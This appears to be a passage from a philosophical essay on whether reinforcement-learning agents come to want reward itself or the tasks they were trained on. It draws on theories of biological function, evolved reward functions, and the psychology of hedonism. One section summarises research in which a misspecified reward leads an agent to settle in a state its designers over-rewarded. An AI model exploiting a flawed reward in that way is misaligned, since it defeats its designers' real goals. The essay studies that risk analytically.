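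The strict version of the rule also makes it harder to describe learning that goes wrong. The philosopher Jerome Wakefield discusses a gosling that hatches beside a porcupine. Goslings form a lasting attachment to the first large moving thing they see, usually their mother, so this one will follow porcupines. Wakefield thinks that something in the gosling is malfunctioning. Fagerberg and Garson reply that the attachment mechanism has done what it does in every healthy gosling. Wakefield himself allows that the mechanism would have malfunctioned if it had *failed* to fix on the porcupine. Fagerberg and Garson accept that the outcome is bad for the gosling even though no part of it is malfunctioning.

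Artiga explains such cases differently, by allowing one mechanism to have both an immediate function and a further one. The mechanism that changes a chameleon's skin follows the rule of matching whatever the animal is sitting on, and its further function is to hide the chameleon from predators. On this view, the gosling's mechanism followed its rule but did not achieve the rule's purpose. The same is true of training in the case of the robot that balanced cups on the rim of the bin.

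Neander and Artiga accept several functions along the causal chain, Goode and Griffiths say that which one to mention depends on the explanation, and Fagerberg and Garson accept only the first effect as a function. None of them says that only the last effect counts. They can all agree that the heart is for pumping, and they all know that natural selection kept hearts that pumped because pumping raised fitness. So in the theory of functions, an effect can be what a thing is for even though selection favoured that effect because it led to something further.

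Someone who thinks that only reward is terminal could accept all this and reply that a function isn't the same as a terminal goal. The heart's function is to pump blood, for example, but pumping is also a means to staying alive. The etiological test requires more than a function, because it counts a goal as terminal only if training selected for it "in its own right". This is a fair reply, but it means that the theory of functions no longer supports the argument, which now depends on what "in its own right" means. If it means that training would have kept the disposition even if the effect had led to nothing further, then trash in the bin fails the test, and we have to ask whether reward passes it.

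### What comes after reward

The update comes right after the reward, and we can separate those two as well. If an engineer sets the step size to zero, the computer still records reward but the policy doesn't change. If she instead edits the policy by hand, she can strengthen the habit of releasing cans without any reward. The procedure that ranked reward above trash in the bin now ranks the update above reward. Getting stronger would then be the only purpose of this habit and of every other habit that training has strengthened.

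One can reasonably answer that the update is the act of selection, not one of the effects for which training selects. But the reward signal has its own history, because engineers wrote the reward function for a reason. They reward the robot for putting trash in the bin because they want a clean floor, and they may want a clean floor so that nobody trips. If the robot had earned plenty of reward while the floor stayed filthy, they would have rewritten the function. The reward is therefore also there because of what it leads to, which was the objection to counting trash in the bin as the purpose.

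Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) write in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often include some of their designers' means as well as their ends. They describe an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may dislike vegetables and be eating them for her health. An assistant that assumes she likes them will keep serving her vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream. The paper proves that a common method of learning rewards from people's choices can make this mistake. If people choose between single steps according to where those steps will eventually lead, the method assigns each state's whole future value as its reward.

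Such a mistake can have serious consequences. In the paper's main example, an agent usually waits for a long time in a state with no reward. It then passes through an unpleasant state with a reward of −1 and reaches a good state with a large reward, after which it goes back to waiting. If a round takes 100 steps and the good state's reward is 20, completing rounds yields an average of 0.19 per step. Now suppose that the designers assign the unpleasant state +1 instead of −1, only because they expect it to lead to the good one. Under their rewards, completing rounds yields 0.21 per step, while staying in the unpleasant state yields 1. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues show that in this example even a slight confusion of means with ends has the same effect, provided that the good state's reward is large enough and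 the wait long enough.

For animals, evolution takes the engineers' place. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, model this as one search inside another. During its lifetime, an agent searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Over many lifetimes, evolution searches for a reward function that makes such agents successful. The best reward function r* is

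> r* = arg max E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of everything the agent observes and does while it learns from a given reward function, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. E is the average over the environments the agent may face, and arg max picks the reward function that makes this average highest. In both experiments, the best reward function was something other than a copy of fitness.

In the first experiment, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, which barriers divided into four rooms. Two of the grid's four corners each held a box. Every closed box contained food. When the agent opened a box, it stayed half-open for one step, and the food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately. An open box closed with probability 0.1 at each step. Each meal added 1 to the agent's fitness and left the agent full for one step. The boxes changed position between lifetimes but not during them,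 so each agent had to learn its own route.

Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on whether each box was open, half-open or closed. The agents learned by Q-learning, and the researchers averaged their fitness over 200 sampled environments. In one condition, a lifetime lasted 10,000 steps and there was food throughout. The best reward function for this condition differed considerably from the best one that depended only on meals:

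| Situation | Best reward function | Best one based only on meals |
|---|---|---|
| Full, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Full, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |

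The best reward function rewarded the agent for opening boxes, although an opened box adds nothing to fitness until the agent eats from it. The same thing happened in a harsher condition, where lifetimes lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so no behaviour could raise fitness during that time. The best reward function still penalised hunger less when the agent was beside a half-open box (−0.01) than otherwise (−0.05). The agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, so it had already learned to open them when food arrived.

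With the best reward function, agents ran back and forth between the two boxes and ate from both. With the best meal-based function, they mostly picked one box and waited beside it for the lid to close. Running was better because the trip took fewer than ten steps on average, and an open box took about ten to close. Some other functions rewarded play too much, and their agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

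In the second experiment, the difference was very large. The environment was a grid of nine squares with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. The agent couldn't see the worm until it was on the same square. Whenever it ate one, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent planned with a learned model of its environment, but the model used only the agent's current observation. It had no record of which corridors the agent had just checked, and it kept predicting worms where the agent had found them before.

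The reward had two parts, one for eating and one for doing something that the agent had not recently done on that square. Singh and colleagues searched for the best way to weight them, again averaging over 200 environments:

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
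| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Agents rewarded only for eating did much worse than agents that got no reward. They kept planning around worms that weren't there and got stuck. The best reward weighted novelty almost seven times as heavily as eating, and agents that received it ate more than 370 times as many worms as those rewarded only for eating.

Rewards of this kind make up for the agent's limitations, such as a short life or a poor memory. Singh and colleagues note that a learner with unlimited time, a stable environment and a suitable algorithm could reach the best behaviour with a simple reward for fitness. They quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who reached a similar conclusion about people. Someone who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by caring about descendants directly, but anyone else does better by caring about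 intermediate things such as food and sex.

The best reward function was certain to do at least as well as the best one that copied fitness, since the search included both. The experiments show how far apart the two can be, and why. The simulated worlds are very small, and in the first, the researchers chose the rate at which boxes closed so that running between them would be worthwhile. The computer also tried candidate functions one after another, so the simulations indicate what selection would favour but don't reproduce how any animal's rewards evolved.

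In the simulations, opening boxes earned reward, but the search kept that reward function because its agents ate more. Anyone who disqualifies trash in the bin as a terminal goal because training kept it for the sake of reward should also disqualify the reward for opening boxes, because the search kept it for the sake of meals. Singh and colleagues similarly say that sex is more directly connected with animals' evolutionary success than childhood play is, but that both only predict that success. For animals, then, the chain ends in fitness, not reward. The robot's reward serves its engineers' wishes, which were themselves shaped by learning and evolution, so the same reasoning makes dropping cans into a bin a means to the reproductive success of the engineers' ancestors.

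### Why one might still stop at reward

Butlin gives the best reason for stopping at reward, by distinguishing the functions of a system's parts from the goals of the whole system. A part gets a function when learning or selection preserves it because of its effects, but much more has to be true for the whole system to have a goal.

According to Butlin, any selection or learning process that creates standards of success involves an entity that the process changes, an environment that gives the entity inputs and receives its outputs, and feedback that determines which of the entity's features remain. In natural selection, the entity is a population, and the feedback is how many offspring its members have. In the robot's training, the entity is the robot's policy, and the feedback is reward together with the next camera image. The training process adjusts the policy in ways that usually make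 greater reward more likely.

This provides a principled answer to the regress, although Butlin does not present it as one. Fitness and clean floors may explain why there is a reward function at all, but they do so through other processes, in which evolution changed a population of animals and the engineers changed a piece of software. Neither fitness nor the cleanliness of the floor enters into the update to the robot's policy. So if we ask only about the process that shaped this particular learner, the chain stops at reward, even if reward serves some further purpose.

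The whole system has a goal only if the feedback also allows it to produce some outputs because of what they make possible later. A reinforcement learner meets this condition by using information about what followed its earlier outputs. The robot drives towards a can because driving there has tended to increase the total reward for the episode. This explanation is about the whole robot, since the whole robot moves through the room.

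Systems without this kind of history can have functions but no goals. AlexNet contains patterns of weights whose function is to label pandas correctly, but its label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. Butlin also generally excludes programs that solve bandit problems. Such a program chooses repeatedly among several options, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines, and learns which one gives the most reward. Its choices don't change the situation it will face next, so in his view learning to maximize reward is not enough to have a goal.

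This account allows both of the answers about the robot that seemed attractive at the beginning. The weights that make the robot release cans over the bin can have the function of getting trash into it, because this is one effect that led training to preserve them. The robot as a whole, however, succeeds to the extent that it accumulates reward. For Butlin, the frozen robot still counts as an agent because its actions result from the right kind of learning. Its standard of success would presumably still be reward, although it no longer receives any, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping.

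But Butlin cautions that his standard of success does not describe what an agent has in mind. Suppose that a head teacher renews only the contracts of teachers whose pupils do well in exams. After ten years, the exam results explain why these teachers are still at the school, and by the school's standard a teacher succeeds when the results are good. One of them may still care only about getting children to love history. We would have to look at something other than how the school judged her to find out what she wants.

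## The reply from proximate and ultimate causes

The exam results explain why the history teacher still has a job, but not why she spends her evenings looking for a better way to teach the French Revolution. Biologists routinely distinguish these two kinds of explanation, and the most natural reply to the argument about reward uses the same distinction.

### Why a warbler flies south

The standard statement of the distinction comes from the Harvard biologist Ernst Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*. He asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire set off for the south on the night of 25 August, and he listed four causes that he considered equally legitimate:

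- The warbler eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter.
- Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right signals. The screech owl nesting next to it has not, and stays put.
- The hours of daylight had fallen below the level at which the bird becomes ready to leave.
- A mass of cold air passed over that day, with winds from the north.

Mayr called the daylight and the cold air, acting on the bird's physiology, proximate causes. He called the lack of winter food and the inherited disposition ultimate causes, which worked through natural selection over many thousands of generations. He thought biologists could have avoided many heated arguments by noticing that one side was discussing proximate causes and the other ultimate ones. For example, early writers explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Jacques Loeb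 objected that even the youngest tadpole, which can't live on land, will grow legs if it eats thyroid gland. Both explanations can be correct, because the early writers gave an ultimate cause and Loeb gave a proximate one.

The word "ultimate" has two unrelated meanings here. An "ultimate cause" is an evolutionary reason why a mechanism exists, while an "ultimate desire", as philosophers use the term, is a terminal desire.

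Two years later, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen (1963), in *On aims and methods of Ethology*, distinguished four problems in the study of behaviour: causation, survival value, development and evolution. Mayr's list for the warbler has no entry for development, meaning how the individual comes to behave as it does while it grows up. For some birds this includes learning from others, as Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, point out. The same questions apply, with some strain, to the robot:

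| Question | Why the warbler flies south | Why the robot drops cans into the bin |
|---|---|---|
| Causation: what sets the behaviour off? | Short days and cold air | The camera shows a bin below the gripper |
| Development: how did the individual come to do this? | It grew up with an inherited readiness to migrate, perhaps with some learning | Training strengthened the habit after each reward |
| Survival value: what good does it do? | The bird doesn't starve | The robot doesn't reproduce, but its owners keep it because it cleans floors |
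| Evolution: how did the behaviour arise over generations? | Natural selection favoured ancestors that left in time | Engineers designed this robot and its predecessors |

### Wanting the child fed

Natural selection explains why parents look after their young, since parents who did so left more surviving offspring. It doesn't follow that parents want to leave copies of their genes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* makes the same point about thirst. We may desire water only because the desire helped our ancestors spread their genes, but we still desire water, not the spread of our genes. William James compared such cases to a ship that burns coal to cross the ocean. The coal is a cause of the voyage but not its purpose. Simon Blackburn uses the term "biologist's fallacy" for inferring what people really want from their genes' success at replicating.

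Parents' behaviour supports this. David Hume described a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child, then dies of grief when the child's death frees her from that work. He was arguing against the view that people act only out of self-interest, but his example is also evidence against a hidden wish for gene copies. A mother with that wish would have done better to save her strength for her next child. Francis Hutcheson wrote in 1725 that an honest farmer would say he loves his children without any thought of his own good. People are often wrong about their own motives, so the farmer's word isn't conclusive. But he had never heard of genes, and it is hard to see what in his mind could have represented them.

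According to the reply, the robot is like the parents. Reward explains why the robot seeks trash, but it isn't the robot's goal. We can explain why the robot is crossing the room by saying that there is a can on the far side, or that crossing rooms to reach cans led to reward in training. Both explanations are true, and neither is a reason to doubt the other.

Tooby and Cosmides (1992), two founders of evolutionary psychology, gave the underlying idea its best-known wording when they wrote in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Their reason was that natural selection can't tailor an individual organism's behaviour to the specific situation it is in. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* illustrates the idea with taste. If our taste buds maximized fitness, people who ate too many calories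 and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Instead, we keep the tastes that benefited our ancestors.

The slogan alone proves less than the example. A chess program only executes instructions, yet it pursues good positions by executing them, so an organism that executes adaptations might pursue fitness too. The taste for cheeseburgers is evidence against this because it persists when cheeseburgers no longer serve fitness, whereas a chess program that pursues good positions will choose a different move when its old one leads to a bad position.

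Mayr likewise attributed purposes to individuals, not to the process that produced them. He wrote that a bird that begins its migration acts purposefully because it follows an inherited program, whereas natural selection has no purpose. He counted a programmed computer as an "individual" in this sense, so he would not have objected to the idea of a robot with its own purposes.

### How closely training resembles evolution

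The example of parents shows that a process can select creatures for producing an effect without making them want that effect. This one clear case is enough to refute the inference that creatures must want whatever they were selected for producing, however much robots differ from parents. For the example to also support the prediction that robots trained with reward will usually not seek reward, training would have to resemble evolution in whatever respects kept parents from wanting copies of their genes.

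One difference is that the robot acquired its habit within its own lifetime, which is why the table lists reward under development. Mayr also treated learning as happening within an inherited program, and he noted that some programs are more open than others. A young cowbird raised in the nest of another species seeks out other cowbirds as soon as it is independent, although it has never seen one. A gosling inherits only the capacity to form an attachment, which is why one could end up following porcupines. The robot began with an almost random policy, which is more open still. Reward acted on the individual robot, as the cold air acted on the warbler, so in Mayr's terms it is not an ultimate cause of the robot's behaviour.

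This is partly a matter of labels, but Tinbergen's scheme still distinguishes how the robot acquired its habit from what triggers the habit now, and the reply depends only on that distinction. The scheme itself is also open to question. Taborsky (2014) points out that Tinbergen himself noted a certain illogicality in it.

But the difference in timing matters whatever we call it, because Tooby and Cosmides' reason for denying that organisms maximize fitness doesn't hold for a robot in training. When the technician unplugged the cable, a single unrewarded success made the robot less likely to release the can. The training process responded to one robot in one situation. By contrast, a father whose only daughter decides never to have children loves her as much as before, even though he may leave no further copies of his genes.

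Even in training, however, each update comes after the action. The next time the robot opens its gripper, it runs the policy that earlier updates produced. Once the engineers freeze that policy, reward can't correct the robot, just as natural selection can't correct the father. Tooby and Cosmides' description therefore fits a frozen robot well, but fits a learning robot only between updates.

Reward also differs from fitness in how easily an individual can detect it. An animal cannot sense how many copies of its genes it will leave, but ancestral parents could hear a child crying. If this is why evolution made parents care about children instead of genes, the explanation may not apply to reward, which exists as a number at every step of training. In the simplest setup, the number goes to the training computer and the robot's policy receives only the camera image. But an engineer can give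 the policy its latest reward as an input, and many agents learn to predict reward. Singh and colleagues describe agents with an "adaptive critic", a component that estimates how much reward will follow each state. The agent then tends to choose actions that lead to states with higher estimates.

An agent like this has the means to represent reward, whereas Hutcheson's farmer had no means to represent genes. The agent could therefore desire reward, but this doesn't show that it does, just as the history teacher can look up her pupils' exam results whenever she likes and still not care about them.

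Natural selection also works on populations, while a gradient update changes a single policy. Selection doesn't change an animal's own genes, only how common they become in later generations. Mayr stresses that mutations occur regardless of what the organism needs, so selection can only sort them afterwards. A policy-gradient update is calculated from the reward, so chance enters mainly through which action the robot tries.

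Such a direct method ties the learner's behavior more closely to reward in one respect, since a habit that stops earning reward can fade within days instead of generations. But the calculation concerns how likely an action is in a given situation. It can make the robot release cans over bins more reliably without making it release them for the sake of reward.

The largest difficulty for the comparison is that animals have reward as well as fitness. Singh and colleagues match reward in reinforcement learning with an animal's primary rewards, such as those from food, whose effects evolution hard-wired because they mattered for reproduction. Fitness selects the reward function, as it does in their simulations. They add that reinforcement learning researchers would do better to say "reward signals", because psychologists use "reward" for objects and events such as food, and "reward signal" for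 what neurons in the brain produce.

If this is right, the robot's reward corresponds to a signal in a human parent's brain, not to copies of the parent's genes. To learn from people whether creatures trained by reward come to seek it, we should ask whether parents feed their children for the sake of that signal, or for any pleasure that comes with it. That motive is much harder to rule out than a desire for gene copies, although Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson have tried to do so on evolutionary grounds.

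The comparison with evolution therefore gives the prediction little support, but the refutation still holds. An opponent could say that the inference from selection to desire fails for evolution but works for reinforcement learning, because a learner can detect reward. This adds the premise that agents come to seek whatever their updates depend on, as long as they can detect it. That may be true of some agents, but it is a claim about their psychology, and the argument that only reward can be terminal was persuasive in large part because it made no such claims.

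### Whether learning can be an ultimate cause

Biologists disagree about whether learning is only a proximate cause. Laland and colleagues agree with Mayr that proximate and ultimate explanations answer different questions and shouldn't be treated as rivals, but they think an ultimate explanation can include development. Migration suited Mayr's purposes because the seasons don't depend on whether birds migrate. The peacock's tail is a harder case because it evolved in response to peahens' preferences, which depend partly on each peahen's experience as she develops. Those preferences also evolve in response to the tails. Similarly, earthworms alter the soil they live in, and the altered soil affects which earthworms survive.

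In this respect the robot is more like an earthworm than a warbler, because what it learns depends on what it already does. If it never opens the closet, it won't learn that there are cans inside. A full explanation of its habits would have to include its earlier habits as well as the reward function.

The disagreement is sharpest over culture. Laland and colleagues hold that people can produce well-designed things by copying some variants more than others, in parallel with the natural selection of genes. Projectile points and electric motors improved through long series of refinements, not because some inventors had more descendants. In laboratory studies of language learning, structure emerged as learners repeatedly passed on combinations of symbols and meanings and kept the ones that were easy to learn. On this view, the ultimate explanation of a cultural trait can be that people copied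 it more than the alternatives.

Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011) take the stricter position, writing in a passage that Laland and colleagues quote that "cultural transmission is a proximate mechanism". On this view, an ultimate explanation of what people say would have to show why saying it does or doesn't benefit their inclusive fitness, roughly their success in passing on genes, including through relatives.

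By this standard, reward is only a mechanism through which an individual acquires habits. Laland and colleagues' view makes it easier to give reward the role that fitness has for parents, but their cultural examples involve learning that passes from one individual to another, unlike the learning of a robot that trains alone and has no successors. The comparison would be closer if the engineers started training each new robot from the previous one's policy.

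The reply doesn't depend on who is right, because coal is not the purpose of the voyage whether we call it a proximate or an ultimate cause. The dispute is a greater threat to the etiological test, which treats training as a source of purposes in its own right. If learning were only a mechanism that serves fitness, learned habits would have to get their purposes from whatever the learning mechanism evolved to do, as Price argued about the mouse that learned to avoid blackberries. The robot's learning mechanism didn't evolve, so the robot's habits would presumably get their purposes from the engineers.

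### What the reply costs the etiological test

Anyone who gives this reply should be able to say which step of the argument fails. The argument's conclusion is that no goal except reward can be terminal, because training selected for all the others only as means. This doesn't depend on the robot having reward in mind, so we can't answer it by denying that the robot does. We also can't answer it by pointing out that the content of the robot's goal is trash in the bin, because instrumental goals have contents too, as when someone with a toothache really wants to see a dentist in order to stop the pain.

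The example of parents answers the objection only if we draw a stronger conclusion from it. Caring for children spread only because it left more copies of the parents' genes, yet parents want their children fed for the children's sake. If so, a goal can be terminal even when the process that produced it selected for it only as a means to something else. This contradicts the fourth step of the argument, that a learned goal is terminal only if training selected for it in its own right. That step comes directly from the etiological test, so accepting this reply means rejecting the test it was meant to defend.

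The test's defenders therefore face a dilemma. If training history determines which goals are terminal, they can't ignore that training kept the habit of binning trash only because it led to reward, and the objection stands unless someone can repair the test. If history doesn't determine this, it gives no grounds for saying that reward is the robot's only terminal goal, but it also gives no grounds for counting trash in the bin as a terminal goal, because the only evidence for that was that the engineers had tied reward to it.

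Suppose every bin in the training rooms looked like a dark circle to the camera. One robot might come to want trash in bins and another to want trash on dark circles, yet their training records could contain exactly the same actions and rewards. In a room with a square red bin and a black circle painted on the floor, the robots would take their cans to different places. If we refuse to infer from the record that either robot wants reward, we have no better reason to infer from it that both want trash in the bin.

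A defender of the test could ask for a more detailed record, including every change to each robot's weights. This might show that one robot had been responding to bins and the other to circles. But then we would be telling the robots apart by how they worked at each stage of training, and how they work now would be the best guide to what they want now.

The same reply undermines the test's verdict that opening the closet door is an instrumental goal. The robot learned to open the door because there were cans behind it. But if being selected as a means doesn't make feeding a child an instrumental goal, it doesn't make opening a door one either. The robot may by now open doors for no further reason, just as Garson's runner came to run for its own sake. We could show the robot that the closet is empty and see whether it still opens the door. That would be a sensible experiment, but it would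 test the robot's present dispositions, and the etiological test was supposed to make that unnecessary.

One could avoid the counterexample of parents' concern for their children by restricting the test to learned goals, since that concern is at least partly inherited. The reply would then lose the example it depends on. But we would still need to know why selection by training makes a goal instrumental when selection by evolution doesn't. Butlin's account offers a possible reason, since it considers only the process that shaped the particular learner. That process ends in reward, which counts against the reply.

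Without the test, we also lose the convenience of reading a robot's goals off its training records. Losing the test's other advantage, that a robot could keep a goal it was no longer able to pursue, may matter less. Suppose a fault erases everything in the robot's policy that responds to bins. The robot still has the goal of putting trash in them if we judge by its history, but not if we judge by its present workings. Its present workings seem to be the better guide to its goals. Similarly, a man who has lost all interest in chess no longer wants to win at it, however many years he spent trying. Functions are different, because a heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping.

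An agent's history can still be evidence of what it cares about. Tooby and Cosmides hold that the brain contains its programs because they solved particular kinds of problem in the past. Knowing that human infants were helpless is therefore a reason to look for concern for infants in human parents. Similarly, knowing that a robot trained with cans and bins is a reason to expect it to care about them, or about things that looked like them. But other evidence can outweigh a training record, and the record doesn't rule out reward, because if the robot could detect or predict its reward, then reward accompanied its successes at least as reliably as the bin did.

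## Desires strengthened by pleasure without being desires for pleasure

The robot's reward is more like the pleasure a father gets from feeding his child than like copies of his genes. So the argument about reward has a human version, which philosophers were debating long before anyone trained a robot. If people keep only the desires that bring them pleasure or some other reward, perhaps they want everything else as a means to that reward.

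The debate was mostly about psychological egoism, the view that all our terminal desires are for our own good. Psychological hedonism is the version that says our only terminal desires are for pleasure and for avoiding pain. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pam saves Jim from a burning office building. An egoist can agree that Pam wanted Jim to live, but will say she wanted it for the sake of something else, such as the good feeling of being a hero.

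### Slote's argument from learning theory

One old argument for egoism is that we always act on our own desires, so we must always be after our own satisfaction. This relies on two meanings of "satisfaction", because a desire is satisfied when the desired thing happens, whether or not anyone feels satisfied. Michael Slote considered the philosophical arguments for egoism fallacious but thought psychology might provide a better one.

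*An empirical basis for psychological egoism* (Slote, 1964) relies on the learning theories of the psychologists Clark Hull and B. F. Skinner. According to these theories, people start life with a few basic drives, such as hunger, thirst and sex. Whatever satisfies one is a primary reward, and all our other motives develop from these drives through reinforcement. For example, a small boy might learn to like pleasing his mother because she feeds him, and then learn to share his toys because sharing pleases her.

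Slote grants that calling a motive selfish just because it had selfish beginnings would be a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a thing by its origin. The boy may grow up to give to charity for reasons unrelated to his mother's cooking.

Slote therefore needs a claim about what sustains the motive now, and the same theories provide one. A motive shows functional dependence if it would die out once the primary reward that established it stopped following. Psychologists call this process extinction. If a lever stops delivering food, a rat will press it less and less and eventually stop. Slote holds that the same thing happens to a person's acquired motives. In a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he writes that if we cut off all of a motive's reinforcement by primary rewards, it "actually does extinguish".

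Even if a motive depends on primary reward, egoism does not follow. Suppose the man would lose interest in charity if nobody ever bought him dinner to thank him, but he gives away far more than the dinners are worth. His motive depends on primary reward, yet acting on it leaves him worse off. Slote adds a psychological premise that ties such motives to a net gain in primary reward, and argues that egoism then follows logically. He claims only that the learning theory may be true, so he leaves egoism as an open empirical question.

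The psychologist Gordon Allport had taken the opposite view in 1937. He held that adult motives can become functionally autonomous, meaning they no longer depend on whatever first established them. A man who went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea after he has retired with plenty of money.

The extinction test could in principle settle the matter, but it would be very hard to carry out on people. We would have to cut a motive off from every primary reward, including any that reached it indirectly through friends or reputation, and then wait. If the sailor still longed for the sea after ten years, a follower of Hull could say the longing was fading slowly.

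The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two other difficulties. Children as young as 14 months spontaneously help people they believe need it, and they have probably not yet learned that helping is rewarded. Psychologists have also largely abandoned the theories Slote used, because people learn in ways that conditioning doesn't explain. The first point counts against Slote's account of where concern for others comes from, but an inborn motive might still die out without reward. The encyclopedia also notes that the children's behaviour doesn't show what they ultimately want.

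Neither difficulty arises for the robot, because engineers designed its training to work by reinforcement. If Slote's argument is valid, it should work better for the robot than for people.

But Slote's argument has a gap that more psychology would not close, because a motive can need reward to survive without being a desire for reward. A woman who grows roses might lose interest if they gave her no pleasure for several years. It doesn't follow that she is thinking of her pleasure when she gets up early to water them, or that she would be just as happy to get the same pleasure from a pill and let the roses die. Slote's premise about net gain doesn't help, because it could also be true of someone who has never thought about what her motives bring her. He still has to show that a motive that needs reward to survive is a desire for that reward.

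### Garson's two kinds of hedonism

Garson separates these claims by distinguishing two kinds of hedonism. According to inferential hedonism, the traditional doctrine, people desire anything other than pleasure only because they believe it will bring them pleasure, so every such desire is instrumental by the belief-based definition. According to reinforcement hedonism, terminal desires can have any content, but they persist because of an association with pleasure, whether or not the person believes the association exists.

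The two theories describe a father who wants his sick daughter to recover quite differently:

| Question | Inferential hedonism | Reinforcement hedonism |
|---|---|---|
| What does he want for itself? | His own pleasure | Possibly her recovery |
| What keeps his desire for her recovery going? | His belief that it will bring him pleasure | The pleasure he has actually had from such things, or from imagining them |
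| What would end the desire? | Losing the belief | Losing the association with pleasure |

If reinforcement hedonism is true, the father's desire may have the function of bringing him pleasure while its content is his daughter's recovery. On Garson's theory, the desire can be terminal even if it has persisted only because it brought him pleasure. The argument that only reward can be terminal rules this out, since it counts a goal as terminal only if training selected for it in its own right. A defender of that argument would have to say that Garson has described something impossible. That is hard to maintain, because the description does not seem contradictory, and we can understand the reinforcement hedonist account of the father without knowing whether it is true.

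The example also avoids a weakness in the comparison with evolution. Hutcheson's farmer didn't know about genes, so he couldn't have wanted copies of them, but he knew about pleasure and could have wanted it. Even so, a father's concern for his daughter doesn't become a desire for pleasure just because pleasure sustains it.

Garson argues that pleasure can sustain even a desire that is never satisfied, because imagining its object can be pleasant. This is his reply to the objection that some people keep desires without ever getting the pleasure of satisfying them. A monk may want sex all his life, and many people want world peace. The monk's thoughts provide what Garson calls a "virtual reinforcement scheme", which keeps the desire alive. Someone who enjoys planning revenge may even know that taking it would be no fun. Inferential hedonism can't easily account for this case, because the person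 doesn't believe that revenge would be pleasant. Garson also mentions Parkinson's patients who compulsively seek more of the drug L-DOPA although they don't greatly enjoy it. He doesn't treat them as a refutation of inferential hedonism, because nobody has documented a person who strongly wants something and expects no pleasure from it at all.

Garson presents his theory as a way to reconcile two traditions. Jeremy Bentham wrote that nature had placed us under the governance of pain and pleasure. Joseph Butler had argued earlier in the eighteenth century that our appetites are for external things. He said we get more pleasure from eating food than from swallowing a stone only because we already have an appetite for food. This argument doesn't refute hedonism because, as Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson point out, the appetite for food may itself come from a desire for pleasure. But Butler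 could still be right that our appetites are for external things. Garson can accept both views, since pleasure can govern which desires we keep even if those desires are for external things.

### Whether the second kind is hedonism at all

If reinforcement hedonism lets people care about others for their own sake, why does it count as hedonism? Garson answers that the essential claim of hedonism is that our concern for others depends on its real or supposed effect on our pleasure, so the concern would disappear if that link were broken. Both of his theories have this consequence.

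Egoists and their opponents disagree about what people ultimately want, and reinforcement hedonism is compatible with the opponents' view. Slote's functional dependence is close to reinforcement hedonism with primary reward in place of pleasure. If so, extinction could at most establish a theory compatible with altruism, the view that some of our terminal desires are for the good of others, whereas Slote wanted to establish that we have no such desires.

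Another worry is that the theory is trivial, because "pleasure" may just mean whatever reinforces desires. Garson admits that he has no precise definition of pleasure and expects neuroscience to supply one. But he argues that the theory could be false, since something other than pleasure could reinforce a desire. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has suggested, for example, that repeated drug use makes part of the brain's dopamine system oversensitive to drugs, so that an addict keeps wanting them long after they stop being enjoyable. Garson adds that the theory would be undermined if dopamine signals turned out to cause pleasure and the strengthening of desires separately. Pleasure would then accompany the strengthening without causing it, much as the grey walls accompanied the robot's reward.

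For the robot, the corresponding theory is close to trivial, since reward is by definition what updates the policy. We can't infer the robot's goals from the theory.

Garson thinks the most serious objection is that pleasure may be only one of several things that sustain terminal desires. He has no argument against this and says it is an empirical question. That is a large concession, because the theory's distinctive claim is that only pleasure sustains them. But the distinction between what sustains a desire and what the desire is for would still hold if several mechanisms sustained terminal desires.

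The philosopher Carolyn Morillo ignored that distinction when she used neuroscience to defend hedonism in 1990. Studies of rats suggested to her that the brain's reward centre, which drives motivation, is also its pleasure centre. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she concluded that we ultimately desire internal "reward events", though she called the idea highly speculative. Timothy Schroeder replied in 2004 that Berridge and his colleagues had manipulated rats' brains so that the animals' motivation to get something no longer matched how much they liked it. He thought it more likely that the reward centre can activate the pleasure centre indirectly. But even if Morillo had been right about the anatomy, she would have shown only where motivation comes from. Signals from a single centre for reward and pleasure could still cause a rat to want food.

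### The rat and the sugar water

Garson draws his evidence that pleasure works in the way he describes from the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson. In Dickinson's theory, two systems control behaviour. One represents goals and what causes what, so its states are at least similar to beliefs and desires. The other consists of reflexes, habits and conditioned associations, and it responds to bodily needs such as hunger and to dangers such as poisoning. The first system can adopt goals that harm the body, as people often do. Pleasure and pain are the interface between the two systems. When a goal leads to something the body needs, the animal feels pleasure and comes to value the goal more. When it leads to harm, the animal feels bad and comes to value the goal less.

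In one of Dickinson's experiments, the experimenters induced nausea in a rat several hours after it drank sugar water. The rat's system of reflexes came to associate sugar water with nausea, but its goals didn't change. When it next had the chance, it went for the sugar water as before. As soon as it tasted the sugar water, it felt sick, and it quickly lost interest.

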